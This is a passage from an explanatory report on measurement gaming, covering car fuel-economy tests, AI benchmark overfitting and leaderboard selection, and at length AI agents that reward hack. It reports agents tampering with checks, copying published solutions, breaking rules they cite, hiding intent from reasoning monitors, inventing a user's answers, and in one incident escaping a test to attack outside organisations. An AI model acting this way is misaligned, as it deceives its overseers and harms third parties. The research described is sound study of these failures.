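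Europe introduced a more realistic test in 2017, and since 2021 new cars with combustion engines have had to carry a meter that records their fuel use. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gives the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars used 23.7% more fuel on the road than in the test, and diesels used 18.1% more. The gap for the two together was 21.2%, about half of what it had been under the old test.

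That sample covered only 7% of the cars registered that year, and the sampled cars were heavier than average. Díaz and colleagues later used meter data from about eight million cars. The table gives their estimates of the gap.

| Year of registration | Petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

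The rise from 18% to 19% is small enough that differences between the samples might explain it, since the 2023 figure covers a much smaller share of cars than the 2021 figure. The rise for plug-in hybrids is far too large to explain that way. The European Environment Agency has since published data that include cars registered in 2024. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) analysed them in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* and found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road, against 24 in the official test. Conventional cars averaged 169 on the road, so the plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less.

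### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery or its engine, so its official emissions rating depends on how much electric driving the regulator assumes. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the regulator assumes 80% electric driving, the official figure is 30 grams. If the owner seldom charges the car and drives only 20% of the distance on electricity, it emits an average of 120 grams, four times the official figure.

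Much of this gap is not gaming in the sense used here, because regulators chose the assumption and drivers decide whether to plug in. But a carmaker can lower its official average by selling more plug-in hybrids, or by giving them a longer electric range, whether or not anyone charges them. From 2018 to 2023, official emissions from new cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission vehicles, such as fully electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by an estimated 1%.

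The EU lowered the assumed share of electric driving for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans to lower it again in 2027. According to T&E's *Still smoking*, carmakers offset about three-quarters of the 2025 correction's effect on upgraded models by extending their electric range. The extra range would be an improvement if owners used it. The carmakers' trade association wants to cancel the 2027 correction. A preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026).

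The fuel meters may become less reliable. A bad reading currently has little consequence for a carmaker, because the CO2 targets depend on the official test. The Commission is considering whether to adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030 if the gap between its official and real-world emissions grows. That would close a loophole, but it would also give carmakers a reason to game the meters. Carmakers install the meters and collect much of the data themselves, though regulators check the meters' accuracy before a model goes on sale.

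### When gaming helps buyers

Reynaert and Sallee argue that a false fuel rating can leave car buyers better off overall, even though it misleads them, if a policy would otherwise force carmakers to sell them cars they like less.

Suppose a strict standard would raise the price of a car by €1,500 and save its owner €900 in fuel. If the carmaker complies honestly, the buyer is €600 worse off. If the carmaker games the rating instead, the price and fuel bill don't change, but the buyer may be misled into a mistake, such as choosing a bigger car because its fuel bill looks low. If that mistake costs €50, the buyer is still €550 better off than under honest compliance.

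Without a standard, the same false rating harms the buyer. The carmaker has no compliance cost to avoid, but it can charge more for a car that seems cheap to run. If it adds €300 to the price, the buyer loses that amount as well as the €50 from choosing the wrong car.

Reynaert and Sallee simulated the European car market to compare buyers' gains from lower prices with their losses from mistaken choices. Under a binding standard, the gains were typically about ten times the losses. In their published article (2021), they report that buyers gained on balance under a wide range of assumptions. In the simulations, a standard also roughly tripled the profit a single carmaker could make by gaming while its rivals stayed honest, which suggests why gaming spreads.

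Buyers gain only if the regulator leaves the standard unchanged. A regulator that knows the ratings are gamed can keep tightening the standard until real emissions fall, and carmakers then have to make the costly changes they had avoided.

The calculation also leaves out everyone except the buyer. The standard is meant to limit climate change, but when a rating is gamed, the promised cut in emissions doesn't happen. Reynaert and Sallee value the missing cuts at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, assuming each ton of CO2 does $40 of damage.

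## AI benchmarks and leaderboards

Carmakers knew in advance how their cars would be driven in the official test, and AI developers often know even more about the tests their models will face. A benchmark is a set of tasks, such as labeling a collection of photographs, with a fixed scoring method. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores. The developers are the scored parties, and the scores are meant to show how well a model would do similar work on new material.

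Traditionally, a benchmark's creators split their data into a training set and a test set. Developers can use the training set however they like, but they should use the test set only to measure the finished model. In practice, they run many versions on the test set and keep the changes that raise the score, and thousands of developers may share one test set for years.

In theory, repeated use of the same test should make its scores unreliable. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer writes 1,000 programs that guess at random. The luckiest will score about 51.6%. The developer can get a higher score by reversing the answers of every program that scored below 50%, then taking the majority answer to each question. This will score about 60% on the test, or 79% with 10,000 programs, but still only 50% on new questions.

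The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that with k models and n test questions, the error from picking the best score grows no faster than √(log k / n) if the developer fixed all the models in advance. If each model can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k/n), so the test gives no guarantee once k reaches n. This effect, called adaptive overfitting, can happen without any intent to cheat.

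### Two tests that held up

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited contests on the website Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting to reused test data. Its co-author Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, also worked on strategic classification. In 2019, two studies found much less overfitting than the theory allowed.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and period and paying workers to check the labels. Then they ran models from a ten-year span on both the original and new test sets.

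| Model | Original test | New test | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested existing models on a new set of images. Every model did worse than on the old test, but their order barely changed. The best models lost slightly less accuracy than the others, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted models to the old images. Each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, the figure was 1.7.

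Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. When they used only the images that the workers had found easiest to match to a label, scores were 2 points higher than on the original test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that a statistical bias in matching the two sets for difficulty explained most of the fall, leaving only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount, but the small unexplained remainder suggests that any such effect was probably small.

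Later in 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, again including Hardt, examined 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 entries each. Kaggle scores each entry on two parts of the test set. It shows contestants their score on the public part throughout the contest, but uses the private part to choose the winner. Overfitting would make public scores higher than private ones.

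In most contests the two scores were close, and any overfitting among the best entries typically amounted to less than one percentage point. Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had large average gaps. Four of these had very little independent test data, and the fifth had not split its data randomly. Finer statistical tests still showed more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top entries, so a little overfitting probably occurred.

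Kaggle contestants also had little reason to overfit to the public leaderboard on purpose, because the private score decided who won. A company that advertises its public score has more to gain from doing so.

### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation comes from the Ladder, a method Hardt and Avrim Blum designed to protect contests by giving contestants feedback only when they clearly beat their previous best. Researchers may unintentionally do something similar, because they build on record-breaking models and ignore the rest. In the guessing example, only about seven of 1,000 programs would set a new record, too few for a vote among them to gain much.

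*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), which Hardt co-wrote, offers another explanation. If two models get mostly the same questions wrong, testing the second reveals little more about the test set. The paper also mentions work suggesting that having many possible labels helps. ImageNet has 1,000, so learning that one guess is wrong barely narrows down the right label. Recht and colleagues had little evidence for choosing between their two explanations, the Ladder and a limited range of models.

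These explanations apply to developers who reuse a test carelessly, but not to those who deliberately exploit it or who train a model on the answers.

### What changed with language models

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include benchmark questions and their solutions. This overlap is called contamination. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study of two coding benchmarks that found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, since problems that appear often online may also be easier.

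If a developer accidentally includes a benchmark's answers in its training data, the benchmark has failed, but nobody has gamed it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the inclusion was deliberate, because companies seldom disclose all their training data.

The commercial stakes have also risen. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Many of those scores come from the companies selling the models, and some come from private benchmarks that nobody else can check.

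Even on public benchmarks, companies can report very different scores for the same model. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables that four companies published with new models in the same week. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported 75.4% for its own model, Claude Opus 5, and Google copied that figure, while Meta reported 68.3%. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3%. Meta had no reason to inflate a rival's score, so the companies had probably run the test differently.

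A model's score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Marie cites a case in which a better harness raised a model's score by 10.7 percentage points. A company can try many harnesses on its own model and compare the best result with its rivals' published scores. This breaks no rule, but it makes the company's model look better than it would in an equal comparison.

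### The best of 27

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so there are no fixed questions to leak. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 17 points above another would win about 52% of votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only the best score. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the Llama 4 model near the top of the leaderboard differed from the one Meta released.

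If a company tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to be inflated even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 variants each have a true rating of 1,050. In a test by Singh and colleagues, ratings had a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of 10.7. With errors of that size, the highest of the 27 ratings would be on average 2.0 standard errors too high, so the company would publish a rating of about 1,071.

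| Equally good variants tested | Average inflation of the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 16 points |
| 27 | 21 points |
| 50 | 24 points |

When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to LMArena, one scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes only its best result.

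LMArena's stronger objection is that the inflation is temporary and small, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is consistent with the 24 points in the table, because ratings become more precise as votes accumulate, and about five times as many votes would reduce 24 points to 11. The selection effect doesn't apply to votes cast after the release, so if the site pools old and new votes, 2,000 new ones would cut the 11 points to about 7.

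Singh and colleagues' simulations produced larger gains, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the variants' ratings arbitrarily. The spread matters because, if some variants really are better, part of the gain comes from finding the best one, which LMArena considers a benefit of testing. Whether that gain is improvement or gaming depends on whether voters prefer the variant because it is more useful or only because its style appeals to them.

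Singh and colleagues think only certain companies knew they could test many variants, while LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. LMArena revised the policy in May 2025. If a company tests more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena now labels its score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes have come in. Companies can still keep the scores of unreleased variants private, a practice Singh and colleagues had wanted to end.

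### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. The model reads a description of the problem and writes a fix, which the benchmark checks with tests the model can't see. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked. It became a standard measure of coding ability.

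OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's older models had failed to solve consistently. Of these, 59.4% (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500) had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name the task description never mentioned.

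OpenAI also looked for contamination by using one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. This shows that they were trained on some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores.

A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 84%. Paul cites a score of 93.9% in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, which means the model passed at least 50 of the flawed tasks. It may have guessed some of the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, but it had probably seen others in training.

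The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for retiring it, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model, and it later withdrew its recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some faults lower scores by rejecting correct work, while others raise them by accepting incomplete fixes.

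### Answers hidden in the harness

A developer can also put the answers in the harness. A 2026 audit found that harnesses had been passing answers to models on popular agent benchmarks, which test AI systems on multi-step tasks. Automated tests can't detect this because they check only whether the finished work is correct.

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* acknowledges several instances of cheating. The benchmark's maintainers now remove a submission immediately if they find cheating, but if a model exploits a loophole on its own, for example by finding a solution online, they only score that attempt as zero.

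Developers must now also supply a step-by-step record of every successful attempt, so readers can check whether the model's instructions already contained the answer. A dishonest developer might alter these records before submitting them. The maintainers' notice does not give the share of submissions that cheated.

### Better at ranking than at measuring

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt asks why benchmarks have driven so much progress despite their faults. He concludes that their main scientific contribution is to rank models, not to measure what each can do. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and reports that he considers them broken but fixable.

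The ImageNet study fits this view, since scores fell by more than 10 points while the order held. *Benchmarks as Software* reports defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but largely kept the 19 agents in the same order, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. Paul also found that rankings largely survived when the questions were reworded.

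Treating benchmark scores as measurements of AI capabilities has less support. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that very few tested those capabilities rigorously.

But rankings can be unreliable too. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on one leaderboard and found so much noise that it was unclear when a higher rank reflected a real difference in ability. *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka) found that minor choices about how to run a benchmark could change the order. Such changes can reorder closely ranked models while still separating very weak models from very strong ones, but companies competing for first place care mostly about the order of closely ranked models.

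*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), from Hardt's research group, compared 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. For the models as released, the ranking on one benchmark was a poor guide to the ranking on another. The rankings agreed much better after the group gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark. Unequal preparation had apparently distorted the original rankings, much as unequal gaming distorted the scores in the Kenyan experiment.

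Giving every model the same training before a test could remove much of the advantage a developer gains by preparing a model for that test. But whoever runs the benchmark must be able to train every model, which the owners of closed models may not allow. The resulting ranking also measures the models after this extra training, whereas most customers use them as released.

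## AI agents that exploit the tests they are given

Developers can inflate a benchmark score by choosing what to submit, but an AI agent can also game a test while taking it. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs, editing files and often searching the web. If the task is to write a program that passes ten automated checks, the agent can score ten out of ten either by writing a good program or by tampering with the checks.

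Tampering with the checks is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises developers to design training tasks carefully, because models may otherwise learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

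### How training strengthens a shortcut

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) recounts an early example in which a program learning a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. Nobody had told the program what a race was; it came across a behaviour that scored well, and training strengthened that behaviour.

The same process works on language models. Suppose honest attempts at a hard coding task succeed 20% of the time, a shortcut succeeds 90% of the time, and the model tries the shortcut in one attempt out of 100. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its average score, then

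new odds of the shortcut = old odds × 0.9/0.2

where the odds are the number of shortcut attempts divided by the number of honest ones. The shortcut's share rises from 1% to 4%, 17%, 48% and then 81% in four rounds. If honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, four rounds raise it only to 1.6%. If the task is impossible, the shortcut is the only behaviour that training rewards. Real training methods are more complicated, but they push in the same direction.

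Rogero cites an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research presented o3, an OpenAI model, with conflicts between what people had asked for and what the grading program rewarded. The model strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and did so more as training went on.

### What METR found in 2025

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measured how often an early version of o3 cheated (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in about 30% of runs, including every run of one task. As possible reasons for the difference, METR suggests that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder and that they let the agent see the whole scoring program.

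The 0.7% figure is probably too low. METR found those cases by having another model read the runs, and it checked this method on an older model's RE-Bench runs. There, the monitoring model found four cases of cheating, including two of the three found by a search for unusually high scores. If it also caught two-thirds of the cases behind the 0.7% figure, the true rate would be about 1%, though three cases are far too few for a reliable correction.

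Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of the cheating. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. METR then added various instructions to one RE-Bench task and ran each version 20 times.

| Instruction added | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
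| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs per row, each figure has a standard error of up to ten percentage points, so chance could explain any of the differences from the first row. The instructions may have had a small effect, but they did not stop the cheating.

People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. A few cheated in simpler ways that were not available to the models, such as starting the clock late.

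METR also notes that its tests give an agent no reward for a high score. Cheating on them is evidence that the agent learned to cheat in training and still does so on similar tasks. The condition that gaming must be rewarded therefore applies mainly to training, and an agent may keep cheating where it gains nothing.

### Rates from 0.3% to 80%

The most detailed figures since then come from the security company Dreadnode. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each puzzle, the agent must find a security weakness and use it to retrieve hidden text. A model and a pattern-matching program audited every run, and a person settled their disagreements. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 runs, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Only one model never cheated.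 In nearly all cases of cheating, the agent had searched the web for a published solution.

Two earlier audits of Cybench had found much lower rates. Kouremetis and colleagues cite 0.3% of all logs from NIST and 3.4% of successful runs (16 of 464) from Meerkat, a 2026 study.

Other tests have produced a wide range of rates in between. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful fixes came from finding a known solution. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, in which agents recreate complex programs without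 seeing the original code.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

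| Test | Cases counted | Share with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, NIST | All logs | 0.3% |
| HCAST, METR | All runs by o3 | 0.7% |
| Cybench, Meerkat | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| Cybench, Kouremetis and colleagues | Successful runs | 37.1% |
| Cybench, Kouremetis and colleagues | All runs, including failed attempts to cheat | 33.0% |
| Thaman's benchmark | All runs, lowest and highest model | 0% and 13.9% |
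| SWE-bench Pro, Cursor | Successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% |
| MirrorCode, METR | All attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 | About 80% |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | All runs, lowest and highest model | 0.8% and 62.8% |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the differences come from the denominator. Suppose an agent passes five of 100 runs by cheating. If it also passes 60 honestly, cheating accounts for 8% of its passes, but if it passes only five honestly, cheating accounts for half. The share of passes obtained by cheating therefore rises on harder tasks even if the agent cheats no more often.

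On Cybench, however, the choice of denominator explains little of the difference between reported cheating rates. The 78 cheated passes were 15% of all runs, about 50 times NIST's 0.3%. Meerkat used the same denominator as Kouremetis and colleagues but found a rate one-eleventh as high.

The definition of cheating probably matters more. Kouremetis and colleagues counted as cheating any search that named the puzzle or its contest, even if it found no solution, and any attempt to find the answer in the test environment's files. Their models had web search and no rule against using it, whereas earlier evaluations may have told agents not to cheat. The three audits also covered different models.

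Because a useless search counts as cheating, the 37.1% doesn't show how many passes depended on cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues calculate that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, since only two of its ten passes were clean. But when told not to cheat, the same model passed 11 puzzles, nine of them cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, eight of them clean, to 20 clean passes, so it must have honestly solved at least eight of the 11 puzzles it had earlier passed while cheating. Across all models, the pass rate was 41.5% without the instruction and 42.2% with it. Unless the audit missed a lot of hidden cheating, most models' raw scores overstated their skill much less than the share of cheated passes suggests.

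Gray Swan's average depends on its choice of scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could mean that the model cheats often in one scenario or occasionally in many. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using, which some people would call carelessness.

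Every detection method misses some cases. Thaman found that the agent wrote out a justification in 72% of reward hacking episodes, which makes those episodes easy to detect. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning. Asking them afterwards was no more reliable, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds.

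### Hard tasks and loose tests

Agents seem to cheat more on harder tasks, which is consistent with the training example, where a shortcut spreads faster when honest attempts seldom succeed. In Thaman's tests, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes cheating in some apparently successful runs on tasks that take people many hours. METR concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished.

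Impossible tasks give the clearest measure of how often agents cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents coding tasks that nobody could complete while following the instructions. Any pass had to involve a shortcut, so the researchers did not have to judge the agent's intent. With the loosest instructions, the cheating rate was over 85%, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution.

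AISI once made a cybersecurity test impossible by misconfiguring it. The agent kept trying to cheat until it left the test environment and tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, but the agent did no damage.

Agents also cheat more when the test makes it easy. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed just as many tasks as before. But when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands during training to prevent cheating, its agents tried others.

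Kouremetis and colleagues cite an audit of ten well-known agent benchmarks, which found that an agent could exploit most of them to get a near-perfect score without solving a single task. The audit shows that agents have the opportunity to cheat, but not that they take it. New York's essay marking similarly gave every teacher the chance to inflate a score.

### Telling agents not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues ran every puzzle under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating. The second told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading it from the test's files. The third listed the banned actions in detail, said the test was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

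| Instructions | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Passes that involved cheating | Runs passed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 33.0% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Solve it legitimately | 18.6% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Banned actions and a threat | 8.5% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate without instructions, at 65%, but did not cheat under the strictest ones. A few models cheated more after a warning. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on seven puzzles without instructions, 16 with the milder warning and none with the strictest. In a shorter account of the study, also called *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) says that the strictest instructions backfired in four models. The full paper treats the increases as noise, which is more convincing because each model tried each puzzle only once per set of instructions, and the researchers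 estimate that a model's result could vary by chance by about four puzzles out of 23.

The strictest instructions also changed how agents cheated. Web searches for solutions fell sharply, but attempts to read the answer from the test environment did not. In seven cases the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

These results look inconsistent with METR's finding that instructions hardly affected o3. The models here are newer, and their developers may have trained them to follow instructions better. An agent with a search tool and no rule against using it may also assume that searching is allowed, so an instruction gives it new information. In METR's test, o3 already described its plan as contrary to the user's intention, so "do not cheat" added little. Detailed wording may also help. In *ImpossibleBench*, stricter instructions reduced cheating to as little as 1%.

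Instructions can also increase cheating. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports that of five models told to perform at all costs, all but Claude 3.5 cheated. Telling models not to cheat produced the most runs with no attempt to cheat, but the remaining attempts were more decisive and succeeded more often.

### Training against it

A second model can monitor the agent for cheating during training and penalise it, but METR warns that this may teach the agent to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In the earlier example, suppose the monitor catches 90% of blatant shortcuts and 10% of subtle ones, and that a caught attempt scores zero. Blatant shortcuts now score 0.09 on average, less than the 0.2 for honest work, so they gradually disappear. Subtle ones score 0.81 on average, so if they start as one attempt in 1,000, they make up a fifth of all attempts after four rounds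 and four-fifths after six, while the monitor detects less and less blatant cheating.

Rogero cites an experiment with a similar result. Models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intentions in that reasoning while still cheating. METR recommends using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and then closing them, without punishing the model.

Anthropic has tried inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that a model that cheats is still following instructions. Anthropic had found that models which learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Rogero describes inoculation as more successful than ordinary further training, which removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from complex tasks. Researchers do not fully understand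 why inoculation works, and it has known gaps.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least sometimes, but AISI found no clear trend with capability. It concludes that the details of training, including training meant to make models follow people's intentions, substantially affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues also found no systematic relation between how many puzzles a model could solve and how often it cheated.

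Other studies disagree with them and with one another. According to Rogero's summary, Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same general trend, but with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception. *SpecBench*, a 2026 test of long coding tasks, found that more capable models cheated less.

A more capable model may cheat more or less often. It can find more shortcuts, but it can also do more tasks honestly, and the balance depends on how hard the test is for it. Developers' choices may matter more than either effect. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on one set of tasks, so often that METR did not trust the results as a measure of the model's ability. By December the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's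 list. The tests are different, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI reduced the cheating, but a highly capable model can evidently have a low rate.

Even if the rate of cheating stays constant, a more capable agent can do more damage when it cheats.

### Outside the test

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and attacked several other organisations, apparently to cheat on the test. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had spent more than two months exploiting an internal company system, first to pass messages to each other and later with administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training them, but within days the agents had found a new way to communicate through the same system. They then reached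 the internet and carried out the attacks.

An incident like this shows how far score-seeking can go, but not how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Collections of complaints don't show that either, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without one. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports from users of AI agents, and its classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, which is 6.0% of the complaints.

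The research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). The sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own staff. Because the agents were doing real work, they could not recognise a test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's cars did.

Transluce looked for overselling, which means giving the user a better impression of the work than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a check or review without permission. It used one model to judge each session against detailed criteria and a second to argue against every verdict of severe misconduct. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Between 1.9% and 3.7% of sessions therefore contained at least one, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

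In one severe case, the agent was supposed to ask the user 16 questions about a product. The tool for asking them was broken and returned blank answers, so the agent made up the user's decisions and recorded them as real. No program was scoring this work, so the agent was gaming the user's judgement of whether it had done the job.

The sample is less representative than its size suggests. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user had set unusually explicit rules for reviewing code. Without those sessions the rate would be roughly 1%, unless they were also a large part of the collection. Many other sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions where evasion was possible must be higher than 1.9%. Transluce counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone proved it, and found it hard to detect agents that misled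 people by omission.

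## What separates frequent gaming from rare gaming

AI agents seriously weakened checks in about 2% of real coding sessions but tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one difficult test. Who is being scored is therefore a poor predictor of how often gaming will happen. The table lists the nine cases, with the most usable rate for each.

| Case and scored party | Measured rate | Share of what | Method | What changed the rate |
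|---|---|---|---|---|
| School exams: Chicago staff, New York teachers | 4–5% in Chicago, 44% in New York | Classrooms in a year; papers just below a pass mark | Odd answers plus unstable scores; bunching | Central marking; consequences for weak classes |
| Web search: site owners | 14% | English-language pages in a 2004 crawl | Inspection of a random sample | Ranking updates, for a time |
| Online reviews: restaurants | 16% | Yelp reviews | Yelp's own filter | Among hotels, having to pay before posting |
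| LIBOR: banks | None | | Count of traders' requests at one bank | Not measured |
| Company accounts: large American companies | 10% | Companies in an average year | Frauds found, divided by an estimated catch rate | Possibly stricter audit law |
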